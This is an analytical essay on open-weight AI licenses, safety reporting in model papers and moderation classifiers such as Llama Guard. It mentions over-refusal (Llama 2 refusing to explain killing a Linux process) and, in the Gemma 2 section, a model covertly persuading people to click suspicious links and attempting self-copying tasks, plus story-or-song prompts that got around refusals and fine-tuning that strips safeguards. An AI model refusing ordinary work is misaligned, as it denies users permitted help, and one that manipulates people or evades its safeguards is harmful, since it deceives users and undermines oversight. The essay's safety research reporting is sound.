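Most of the conditions in the Muse terms come from Meta's earlier licenses. The required label follows the pattern Meta introduced with Llama 3. Aleinikov reports that it applies to every product, whereas Moonshot requires a label only for products above its limits. The Llama 2 policy of 2023 already banned military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, while the license for Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no list of banned uses and only requires users to obey the law. Lambert adds that the Muse terms also cover the model's outputs and derived models, which leaves it legally unclear whether developers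 can safely use text written by the model to train others. Meta has had rules about outputs since Llama 2, but Kimi K3's license has no output clause. The Muse output rule fits poorly with Zuckerberg's argument, made two months earlier, that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

The hosting-revenue clause is the exception. The limit in the Llama licenses depended on how many users a company had, whether or not it hosted models for others. The new clause depends on hosting and revenue, as Kimi K3's does, and uses the same revenue amount and time period. The user threshold seems to have disappeared, since Riley, Lambert and Aleinikov don't mention one.

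The circumstances suggest but do not prove that Meta copied Moonshot. Meta knew about Kimi K3, because it included the model in its benchmark comparisons, and it had plenty of time in the 80 days between the two licenses. Several hosting companies that offered Muse Spark Open at launch, including Together AI, Fireworks, Modal and Baseten, were also offering Kimi K3. They had already had to consider Moonshot's terms, so Meta could expect them to accept something similar.

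But the matching number is weak evidence, because other developers had used it too. MiniMax had set a limit of $20 million a year for M3 the month before Moonshot did for Kimi K3. Moonshot had used $20 million a month for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Mistral had done the same for Devstral 2 that December. By October 2026 the figure was common enough that a lawyer could have chosen it without having any one license in mind. Lambert describes the clause as one that several prominent developers were adopting to arrange revenue sharing, and names Moonshot only as an example. Meta has not said where the terms came from. The license section of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026) is a single sentence, which describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

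Shared wording would be better evidence. Copying would be likely if Meta defined a hosted service by "meaningful control" over inputs, as Moonshot and Mistral do. Without such a match, the safest conclusion is that Meta adopted a type of clause that Chinese developers had made familiar. Even that reverses the situation of August 2023, when Alibaba could draw on Meta's license.

Lambert thinks the license is the main thing that could hold the model back. He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, and he calls complex custom licenses an unnecessary strategic risk for laboratories trying to win back users. He admits that licenses have not so far determined which models people adopt.

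### Three companies under three licenses

The clauses would apply differently to three hypothetical companies. The first is a startup that earns $19 million a year, all from selling access to AI models. The second is a large cloud provider that earns $30 billion and also sells access to models, but its products have fewer than 700 million users in total. The third is a social network that earns billions from advertising, had 800 million users in June 2023, and hosts no models for other companies.

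| Company | Llama 2 | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $19 million in revenue | Free to use and host | Free to use and host | Free to use and host, with a label |
| Large cloud provider | Free to use and host | Agreement needed before any commercial use | Agreement needed to sell hosted access |
| Social network with 800 million users | Permission needed for any use | Free, with the model's name displayed | Free, with a label |

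The startup can use all three models now, but if its revenue grows by 10%, it will pass $20 million and need an agreement with Moonshot to keep using Kimi K3. The same happens if a larger company buys it, because Moonshot counts the revenue of affiliates. It would have to stop using Muse Spark Open at about the same size. Under Llama 2 it could grow indefinitely, but it could never use the model's outputs to train a different language model. It would also have to follow Meta's list of banned uses for both Llama 2 and Muse Spark Open.

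The hypothetical cloud provider could sell access to Llama 2 without paying Meta. Some real cloud providers did not qualify for this, because Meta counts users across the whole corporate group and Google's other products have billions. Moonshot's clause covers more than hosting. Because the hypothetical provider already sells access to models, it needs an agreement even to put Kimi K3 into its own commercial product, unless it gets the model through a certified host. Its staff could still use the model internally for free. As Riley describes it, Meta's clause for Muse Spark Open is narrower and applies to selling the model itself as a hosted service.

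The social network, by contrast, cannot use Llama 2 unless Meta agrees, even for an internal experiment. If it had reached 800 million users in 2024, it could have used Llama 2 without Meta's agreement, but not the newest Llama models. It can use Kimi K3 as long as its app displays the model's name. It would lose this freedom if it started selling model access to other companies, because all its advertising revenue would then count toward the $20 million.

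The reversal fits a change in Meta's own business. In July 2023 Meta sold advertising on social networks and had no service selling access to Llama, so rival social networks threatened its business, while cloud providers were useful for distributing the model. By October 2026 developers could reach the Muse models through Meta's paid cloud interface, the Meta Model API, which put Meta in competition with other hosts. The 2023 threshold and the 2026 hosting-revenue clause each protected the business Meta had at the time, and that would have been reason enough to write them regardless of what Moonshot did.

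## Safety reporting in model papers

Safety reports are a better place to look for a norm than license clauses, because a developer can gain by staying silent about its safety tests while rivals publish theirs. Most license clauses served the companies that wrote them. Meta began with a thorough safety report in the Llama 2 paper, which spends about twelve pages on the training that taught the chat models to refuse dangerous requests and the tests that followed.

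### How Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse

Touvron and colleagues deliberately left toxic writing in Llama 2's training text. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents in a sample as probably toxic. They argued that a model trained on text that includes hate speech can be better at detecting it, and that heavy filtering sometimes accidentally removes text about particular demographic groups. As a result, the raw Llama 2 models, which Meta released alongside the chat versions, had no real safeguards. Meta told developers to deploy them only after significant safety tuning.

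For the chat models, annotators wrote prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, along with good answers to them. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. After Meta fine-tuned the models on a few thousand of these examples, the models often wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, so Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The chat model then learns to write answers that score highly.

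Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals can conflict, as when a user asks for instructions for making a bomb. It trained both to minimize −log σ(c − r), where c is the score of the answer that annotators chose, r is the score of the answer they rejected, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity is about 0.13 if a model scores the chosen answer two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer two points higher, in which case training pushes the model to correct the mistake. Meta also trained the models to score the two answers further apart when annotators had strongly preferred one.

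During training, the chat model received the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. For example, a convincing scam e-mail would score well for helpfulness, but the model gets the low safety score instead and learns to refuse. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so marking risky prompts in advance was probably an important second check.

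Meta also used context distillation, in which it put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous prompt, collected the safer answer, and fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the instruction. This made some good answers vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

The safety training also caused some unnecessary refusals. With all the safety data included, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

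Most of these methods came from work outside Meta. Touvron and colleagues credit earlier researchers with context distillation, and they trained the safety reward model partly on comparisons that Anthropic had published. They modeled their set of borderline prompts on OpenAI's work. Meta added a detailed account of the whole process, in a paper about a model that other developers could download and study.

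### Red teaming and the scores of 2023

More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including employees, contractors and specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity and election fraud. Asking for a song or a story reliably got around the early models' refusals. Over several rounds of testing, the number of successful attacks each person found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each new version also resisted, on average, 90% of the attacks that had worked in the previous round.

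In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues reported testing whether the models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They summarized the results in one sentence, calling the findings "marginal" and giving no numbers. Later developers called these dangerous-capability tests and gave them whole sections.

For the main comparison with other models, Meta collected 1,974 adversarial prompts, 623 of which had several turns. Three raters scored each answer from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and Meta counted an answer as a violation if most raters gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2's chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of the other models, which included Falcon and ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023). The Llama 2 models did relatively badly on unqualified advice, partly because they sometimes didn't say that they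 were not professionals.

Touvron and colleagues warned that the raters' judgments were subjective, that the prompts could not cover everything, and that Meta's content standards probably favored its own models. Falcon produced few violations in single exchanges largely because its answers were only a sentence or two long, and many were safe but unhelpful. On an automated test of toxic language, the share of toxic outputs was 24.6% for the largest raw Llama 2 model and 0.01% for its chat version, so the test could hardly distinguish later models from Llama 2.

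None of these tests measured what the chat models would do after someone fine-tuned them to be harmful. This was a serious gap because users can cheaply remove the safety training from models they download. Meta essentially tested Llama 2 as if it were a closed model that users could only send prompts to.

### Mistral's page on guardrails

Mistral AI's paper on its first model, Mistral 7B, followed in October 2023 and gave safety little more than a page. The company treated safeguards as optional. It supplied a system prompt, an instruction that a developer places before the user's conversation, telling the model, among other things, to "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content." With this prompt, the chat version of the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in the company's test. The paper did not report how many the model declined without the prompt.

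Mistral credited Meta in its paper, describing the system prompt as "similar to the work done with Llama 2". It probably borrowed from Meta's safety categories too. Mistral showed that its model could classify prompts and answers as acceptable or as one of three unacceptable kinds: illegal activities such as terrorism, hateful or violent content, and "unqualified advice" on law, medicine or finance. Meta had used almost the same three groups in the same order, with the same label for the last. Since Lample, one of the paper's authors, had come from Meta, the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. Mistral's explicit credit is better evidence of Meta's influence than release dates or similar lists of banned uses.

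Mistral also used Llama 2 as an example of too much caution. Its researchers asked both models, each with its own developer's system prompt, how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Mistral 7B explained the command, while Llama 2 refused because it considered harming processes unethical. Both models answered correctly without the system prompts, so the refusal reflects Meta's prompt more than its safety training. In Mistral's tests on MT-Bench, which measures chat quality, Mistral 7B scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Meta's.

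The model did well on the sorting test, though Mistral did not publish the number of prompts. It wrongly rejected 4.4% of the acceptable prompts. If half the prompts were harmful, as Mistral's description of a "balanced" set suggests, it accepted about 0.6% of the harmful ones.

Mistral reported no red teaming and no tests of dangerous capabilities. It called the chat model a "simple and preliminary demonstration" of how easily others could fine-tune the base model, which may explain why it did so little safety work. Mistral's staff had read Meta's safety section closely enough to reuse parts of it, but evidently felt no obligation to write one of similar scope.

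### Google's reports on Gemma

Google took its approach from its own closed models. Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma*, describe methods in line with those for Gemini, Google's main model family, and report internal red teaming and standard benchmarks for toxicity and bias. They also concede that Google cannot stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, though its terms prohibit this. Touvron and colleagues had acknowledged that some users have bad intentions but had not discussed malicious fine-tuning.

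Mesnard and colleagues write that "restrictive licensing" prevented them from running tests on Meta's Llama 2, so their table of safety benchmarks compares Google's Gemma with Mistral's model instead. The obstacle was probably the user threshold in Meta's license, which Google far exceeded. Meta had promoted open release as a way for the whole AI community to find problems, but its commercial terms excluded one of the laboratories best equipped to look for them.

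Google reported much more about Gemma 2 a few months later. *Gemma 2* (2024) includes a comparison in which human raters found the largest model's answers safer than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 49.6% of cases and less safe in 39.6%. It also has several pages on dangerous capabilities, using methods that Google DeepMind had developed for its own models:

- **Hacking:** The largest Gemma 2 model solved 34 of 76 easier challenges but only one of 26 harder ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed Google model, solved 62 of the easier challenges.
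- **Copying itself:** The model completed none of ten tasks related to setting up copies of itself and acquiring resources, although it managed 22 of 45 intermediate steps.
- **Persuasion:** In a study with human participants, the model secretly tried to get people to click on a suspicious link, and 34% did. Google thought people were probably more trusting in a study than they would be elsewhere.
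- **Weapons:** Multiple-choice questions suggested that the model knew little about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

These tests covered far more than Meta's single sentence on weapons and gave other researchers numbers to compare. But they had the same limitation as the Llama 2 tests, because Google ran them on the model it released and not on versions retrained to do harm.

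Google concluded in each of its first three Gemma reports that the release would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) again based this conclusion on the number of larger and more powerful open models already available. The argument is reasonable for a single small model, but it gets easier to make with every release, because each one adds to the models that the next developer can cite. If every company relies on it, the total risk can grow considerably even though each release seems to add little.

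Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) omits most of the safety evidence found in earlier Gemma reports. It states that the models went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, broke Google's content rules only minimally, and improved on Gemma 3 in every category. It gives no safety scores or results for dangerous capabilities, but it has detailed tables on mathematics, vision and speech recognition. One table gives the largest model a rating of 2150 on competitive programming problems, compared with 110 for the largest Gemma 3 model. Results like those of Gemma 2's hacking tests would have been more useful for Gemma 4 because it is a more capable model.

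### Reports from Chinese developers

Chinese developers' safety reporting has varied widely. Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2 report compared how often several models gave harmful answers in different languages, on subjects such as fraud and privacy. Casper and colleagues found that the 2025 Qwen3 report had one to three sentences on making the training data safer and nothing on whether the model's safeguards would survive tampering.

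DeepSeek published its R1 paper in January 2025 without any safety test results. The paper mentioned training the model to be harmless, and noted that R1 did worse than its predecessor on a set of factual questions in Chinese because this training had made it refuse some of them. A revised version, published in *Nature* that September, included a long safety evaluation. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o's, and found that adding a separate risk-control system improved safety considerably. It also warned that people could weaken a public model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

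The journal's reviewers had reportedly asked for more detail on safety, among other things. Their request explains the change much better than Meta's example, since the Llama 2 paper had been available for eighteen months when DeepSeek first published R1. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, DeepSeek changed its behavior because of professional standards rather than imitation. However, few developers face this kind of pressure, because few model reports go through peer review.

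Moonshot tested its model's safety without a journal prompting it to. Its Kimi K2 report of July 2025 included automated attempts to get around the model's refusals, and compared the results with those for DeepSeek and Qwen models. Model cards are also uneven in what they report about safety. In 2026 Chae and colleagues found that a card's safety content depended more on who had developed the model than on how popular it was. If there were a strong norm of safety reporting, the developer's identity should matter less.

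### Tests after harmful fine-tuning

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, and refusal tests don't measure how much the model can do without them. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned private copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then ran its dangerous-capability tests on those copies.

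OpenAI tested whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, a level in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even OpenAI's own advanced training methods had not brought the model to that level. The retrained copies also performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High.

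The company also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase what open-weight models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. They write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI's test answered a question that Meta had left open in 2023, and it was probably demanding, since few attackers have OpenAI's staff or computing resources. But techniques for improving a model keep getting better, and the weights will still be available when they do. The comparison with existing open-weight models has the same weakness as Google's argument about negligible effects, because every strong release makes the next one look less significant. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to publish,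 although it reported its method, which lets outsiders criticize it.

By late 2025, few other developers were reporting tests of their models after tampering. Casper and colleagues examined reports on ten widely downloaded language models from that year, each from a different developer, and only OpenAI's described such tests. The sample included Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, but not Meta or Mistral. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. These findings do not show that the developers neglected safety altogether, because companies may do such work without publishing it and the review left out ordinary red teaming and refusal tests.

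Another reason model papers don't discuss resistance to tampering is that nobody knows how to achieve it reliably. Casper and colleagues report that when independent researchers attack the best defenses, they last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, a small amount of training. Removing dangerous scientific material from the training data seems to give more durable protection, though one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out toxic language doesn't seem to do the same, so Meta's decision to leave it in Llama 2's data may have mattered little for tamper resistance. Any large developer could test an altered copy of its model, which is more feasible than preventing the alteration.

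The table shows which results the reports contain. An entry of "None" means only that the developer did not publish such results.

| Report | Red teaming or similar attacks | Refusal or content tests | Dangerous-capability tests | Tests after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Over 350 people | 1,974 prompts, rated by people | One sentence, no scores | None |
| Mistral 7B, October 2023 | None | 175 prompts | None | None |
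| Gemma, early 2024 | Internal, no details | Toxicity and bias benchmarks | None | None, but admits the risk |
| Gemma 2, mid-2024 | Artificial adversarial prompts | Comparison with GPT-4o | Detailed, with scores | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | None | None | None | None |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Standard attacks on refusals | Yes, with scores | Detailed, with scores | Biology and cybersecurity |
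| DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*, September 2025 | Standard attacks on refusals | Yes, with scores | None | None, but admits the risk |
| Gemma 4, July 2026 | General statement | General statement | None | None |

The reports do not get steadily better or worse over time. Gemma 2's report is more informative than Gemma 4's, and DeepSeek published two very different accounts of the same model within a year. Mistral is the only developer in the table that clearly drew on the safety section of Meta's paper. Google extended methods it already used for Gemini, and OpenAI applied its existing framework to a new kind of release.

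### Meta's own reports after Llama 2

Meta's next major paper, on Llama 3 in July 2024, reported more about safety. It gave rates of unnecessary refusals alongside rates of unsafe answers, so readers could see the tradeoff between them. It also described studies in which volunteers worked on hacking exercises or on planning chemical and biological attacks, with and without the model's help. Meta found no significant benefit from the model. These studies were a considerable improvement on the Llama 2 paper, which had a single sentence about weapons.

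Meta did not sustain this improvement with Llama 4, which it released in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card but no comparable technical paper. The card described work on weapons, child safety and cyberattacks in general terms, without scores. The change suggests that Meta did not feel bound by a reporting norm, even one it might have started.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a broader view of this decline. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose. Llama 2 ranked first in the first edition, in October 2023, with 54 points. Meta scored 31 in the December 2025 edition.

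| Company | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |

The two editions used different criteria, so part of Meta's drop may come from a harder test, but its rank among the companies scored also clearly fell. The index also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, and a high score does not mean that a model is safe. IBM's score shows that a company can release open-weight models and still disclose a great deal. A public ranking is also a mild sanction, though low scorers do not seem to have lost many users over it so far.

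Meta returned to detailed reporting in 2026 with Muse Spark, a model that was initially closed. It promised a new series of reports covering its risk assessments, test results, reasons for releasing a model and any remaining limitations. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the control of the people responsible for it. The report on the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, is over 110 pages long and includes interviews with the model about its training. Both reports are much closer to what other leading developers publish about closed models than to the Llama 2 paper.

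Muse Spark Open, the downloadable version released in October 2026, came with less safety reporting. Meta announced that it had given the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model had met the release thresholds in the company's safety framework. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Seven weeks later, in early December, there was no sign of the full report.

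Harmful fine-tuning could undo the additional safety training, but the announcement does not mention any tests for this. Fine-tuning a model of this size takes expensive hardware, but that would not stop a well-funded attacker.

The timing of safety reporting matters as much as its content. In 2023 Meta published its safety results together with the weights and held back the one model size whose red teaming was unfinished. People who downloaded Muse Spark Open in October 2026 had only a model card and Meta's assurance that the model had passed its safety tests. If the full report shows a problem, they will already have copies of the model.

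## Developer guides and safety classifiers

With Llama 2, Meta reported its own pre-release safety work and also published a guide for developers building products on the model. In December 2023 it began supplying a classifier to carry out part of the guide's advice. Few other developers wrote a similar guide, but several published classifiers, and their papers give fairly clear evidence of what they took from Meta.

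### The Responsible Use Guide

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) divides the work of building a product into four stages:

1. Choose a use for the model and assess whom it could harm.
2. Fine-tune the model, which includes writing a content policy, preparing representative data, training, and red teaming the result.
3. Filter what users send to the model and what it sends back.
4. Tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and give them a way to report bad answers.

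Meta warned that safeguards trained into the model would not work perfectly and that users might get around them, so for the third stage it recommended checks outside the model. The simplest is a blocklist, which stops any answer containing a listed word. But a list of sexual terms would also stop legitimate medical answers. Classifiers judge the meaning of a text instead, and Meta considered them more effective but harder to build.

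Meta's developer guide offered little to developers who didn't want to build their own safety filter. Its list of ready-made filters consisted of Microsoft's Azure service, a public list of offensive words, and a sensitive-topics classifier from ParlAI, Meta's older chatbot research project. Llama Guard filled this gap five months later.

Developers could ignore any of this advice. Meta claimed in *Responsible AI* that it had followed the guide's main steps when it built its own assistant, Meta AI. New America observed that a developer who followed the entire guide might still run into problems, and thought this probably explained why Meta wrote so much about reporting channels.

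Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), the edition for Llama 3, keeps most of the earlier text but changes the emphasis. It renames the two middle stages "model-level alignment" and "system-level alignment", and now counts input and output filters as part of the system alongside the model. It adds a section on the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, and leaves developers to choose the balance. It recommends Llama Guard 2 by name. For people who have never written a content policy, it suggests the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

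The Llama 3.1 edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (July 2024) adds Prompt Guard, which detects prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), and Code Shield, which detects insecure code. Meta later replaced the guide with its *Developer Use Guide*, which kept the advice on filters and was updated for Llama 4 with advice on reasoning and on agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. In its instructions for developers, Meta writes that they "should deploy appropriate system level safeguards" and names its own.

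### Guides from other developers

Google published the closest equivalent to Meta's guide, a toolkit that accompanied the first Gemma models in February 2024. In an early version, Peran, Meier-Hellstern and colleagues cover setting policies, tuning a model for safety, filtering inputs and outputs, testing, documenting the product, and analyzing the model's behavior. Meta's guide covers most of the same topics in a similar order. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because anyone describing how to build a safe product would probably start with policies and put filters after training.

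Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* draws largely on Google's own work. It includes SynthID, which marks text so that software can later recognize it as machine-written, and the Perspective API, which Google had offered since 2017 for finding toxic comments. The toolkit's main pages don't credit Meta.

Google also gives more practical help to developers who want their own filter. In one tutorial, it fine-tunes a Gemma model on just 200 examples from a hate speech dataset and gets an F1 score of 0.80, which rises to 0.84 with 800 examples. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful, and a perfect score is 1. Google "strongly recommended" classifiers but didn't require them. It also warned that its own Perspective API, at launch, mistakenly gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity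 groups, because words for those groups often appear in abuse.

IBM may have borrowed the title of Meta's Responsible Use Guide. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), a paper on IBM's classifiers, links to an IBM document with the file name "responsible-use-guide". The match suggests that Meta's guide was a familiar template by then, but "responsible use" is also a common corporate phrase.

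Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek do not appear to have published a comparable guide. Mistral's documentation has a short section on guardrails built around the system prompt from its first paper. Alibaba's usage policy lists banned uses but doesn't explain how to prevent them, and DeepSeek's instructions for its downloadable models are mostly technical. Nobody seems to have criticized these companies for not publishing a guide, so publishing one fails the sanction test for a norm.

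### How Llama Guard works

Before Llama Guard, developers could use moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) identified four problems with these services. The services did not distinguish a user's question from an assistant's answer, and they applied fixed rules. Developers could reach them only through an API and so couldn't retrain them. The services also used small models that were less capable than large language models.

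Meta fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model to classify conversations. Each input has four parts: an instruction on whose messages to check, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model generates "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the categories involved.

In the paper's example, a user asks "How do you buy a tiger in America?" and an assistant replies "Go to the zoo, steal one." Llama Guard checks the question and the reply in separate runs.

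| Part | Checking the question | Checking the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Look for unsafe content in the user's messages | Look for unsafe content in the assistant's messages |
| Categories | O1 Violence and Hate, O2 Sexual Content, O3 Criminal Planning, and so on | The same list |
| Conversation | The question about buying a tiger | The question and the advice to steal one |
| Output | safe | unsafe, then O3 on a second line |

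The question is harmless, but the reply encourages theft, which belongs under Criminal Planning. Because Llama Guard classifies the two separately, a developer can accept the question and replace the reply, whereas a filter that treated them as one text could only block or allow the whole exchange.

Developers can change the list of categories without retraining the model. The makers of a tool for crime novelists could delete Criminal Planning, and the model should then label the advice about the zoo as safe. Inan and colleagues trained it to do this by removing the violated categories from some examples and changing the correct answer to "safe". Developers can also adjust how strict the filter is by setting a threshold for the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe". A children's app might block anything above 20%, while a research tool might block only what is above 80%.

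The training set was small by the standards of language models. Meta's red team labeled 13,997 prompts and answers, using prompts from a dataset Anthropic had published, and the researchers trained on three quarters of them. The examples were unevenly distributed, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

### The results of 2023 and later versions

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with two older services on Meta's own test data and two public datasets. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a classifier separates harmful texts from harmless ones across all levels of strictness. A perfect classifier scores 1.

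| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, real questions to a chatbot | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard has a large lead on the first two rows partly because Meta labeled that data using the same categories it had trained the model on. The public datasets allow a fairer comparison, and on those Llama Guard was about level with OpenAI's service. When the researchers added a few examples of each category to the input, Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's data rose to 0.872, slightly above the OpenAI service's score.

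Llama Guard's main limitation was that Meta had fine-tuned it only on English and didn't guarantee that it would work in other languages. Yet Meta had told developers to filter every language used where their product was available. Developers outside English-speaking markets therefore could not use Llama Guard to follow this advice until July 2024, when Llama Guard 3 added several languages.

Meta also changed Llama Guard's categories. The first version had six, which Inan and colleagues called a sample because the industry had no standard set. Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, had eleven, which Meta based on the MLCommons hazards. Llama Guard 3 added others, including abuse of tools that run code. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, also checks images.

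Newer versions of Llama Guard have not always done better on text. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives Llama Guard 3 an average F1 of 79.4 out of 100 on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. In IBM's tests, Llama Guard 2 scored slightly above Llama Guard 3. Both companies had competing products to promote, but neither had an obvious reason to favor one version of Llama Guard over another.

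The license also makes Llama Guard 3 harder to adopt, although Meta said in 2023 that it wanted to standardize safety tools. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers the model and includes a user threshold, an acceptable use policy and naming rules. A company that used Llama Guard 3 to label training data for its own classifier would have to begin that classifier's name with "Llama".

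### What later classifiers took from Meta

Google's paper, *ShieldGemma* (2024), lists Llama Guard first among current filters. Google trained on 10,500 examples specifically to match the amount of data Meta had used, and it used Inan and colleagues' method of testing one category at a time. But Google chose its own categories and a different format, in which ShieldGemma gets one rule at a time, such as a ban on hate speech, and answers "Yes" if the text breaks it or "No" if it doesn't.

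IBM used Llama Guard as a baseline for Granite Guardian but took its format from Google's ShieldGemma. Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that their template resembles ShieldGemma's in accepting new risk definitions. The wording is also close. Google's instruction begins "You are a policy expert trying to help determine whether", and IBM's begins "You are a safety agent trying to help determine whether". IBM also kept the markers that open and close a turn in Gemma's chat format, although its own Granite models use different ones. The categories come from IBM's AI Risk Atlas. Besides detecting harmful content, Granite Guardian can check whether the documents a system has retrieved support its answer.

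Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is closer to Llama Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* cites Meta's classifier as widely adopted and, like Inan and colleagues, treats classification as an instruction-following task, with the categories and the conversation in the instruction. Like Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard outputs a safety label and a category. Alibaba wrote its own list of nine categories. One of them, "Politically Sensitive Topics", covers false information about government actions and historical events and probably reflects Chinese content rules.

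Alibaba added a third label, "controversial", for texts that one company might allow and another might block. Its researchers trained a strict and a lenient classifier on half of their data, ran both on the other half, and labeled a text controversial if their results differed. Nvidia had already used a similar label, "needs caution", in its Aegis safety dataset. A second version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the chat model is still writing it, so a developer can stop a harmful answer partway through.

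OpenAI didn't mention Llama Guard when it released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) traces the model to Safety Reasoner, an internal tool, and contrasts the model with the company's older moderation service. A developer supplies a written policy and a text, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy before giving its decision. For example, a gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating. The nonprofit ROOST, which helped test the model, called it the first open-source reasoning model to let users bring their own definitions of harm. The limit to reasoning models is important because Llama Guard had accepted new categories in its input since 2023.

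The table gives the main comparison each company reported. The companies used different measures and datasets, so scores can't be compared across rows.

| Classifier | Date | Measure | Its score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | July 2024 | Average AUPRC on two public datasets | 0.845 | 0.737 for the first Llama Guard |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | December 2024 | F1 on combined public datasets | 0.758 | 0.723 for Llama Guard 2 |
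| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | October 2025 | Average F1 on English prompts | 90.0 | 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | October 2025 | Share of texts classified correctly under every policy | 46.3% | 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning |

Nvidia went further than any of these companies by building on Meta's weights. It fine-tuned Llama Guard to make its first Aegis classifiers in 2024, and later fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to make NemoGuard. Inan and colleagues had encouraged this kind of use. They had found that Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the ToxicChat training data to do about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. In Alibaba's tests, NemoGuard scored 82.9 on English prompts, higher than both Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4.

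In November 2024 Mistral opened a hosted moderation API that classifies single texts or whole conversations into nine categories. Developers send text to Mistral's servers and can't download the classifier, so the API resembles OpenAI's moderation service more than Llama Guard. Three of the categories cover health, financial and legal advice, which Mistral's first paper had grouped as "unqualified advice".

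DeepSeek describes the risk-control system for its own service in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, rather than releasing a classifier. The system compares each request with a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a prompt that sets out safety rules. V3 then assesses whether the service should withdraw the answer. The paper includes the prompt, so other developers can build a similar system with any capable model. The design is much like Llama Guard's, but without a specially trained classifier.

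### The influence of OpenAI, Anthropic and MLCommons

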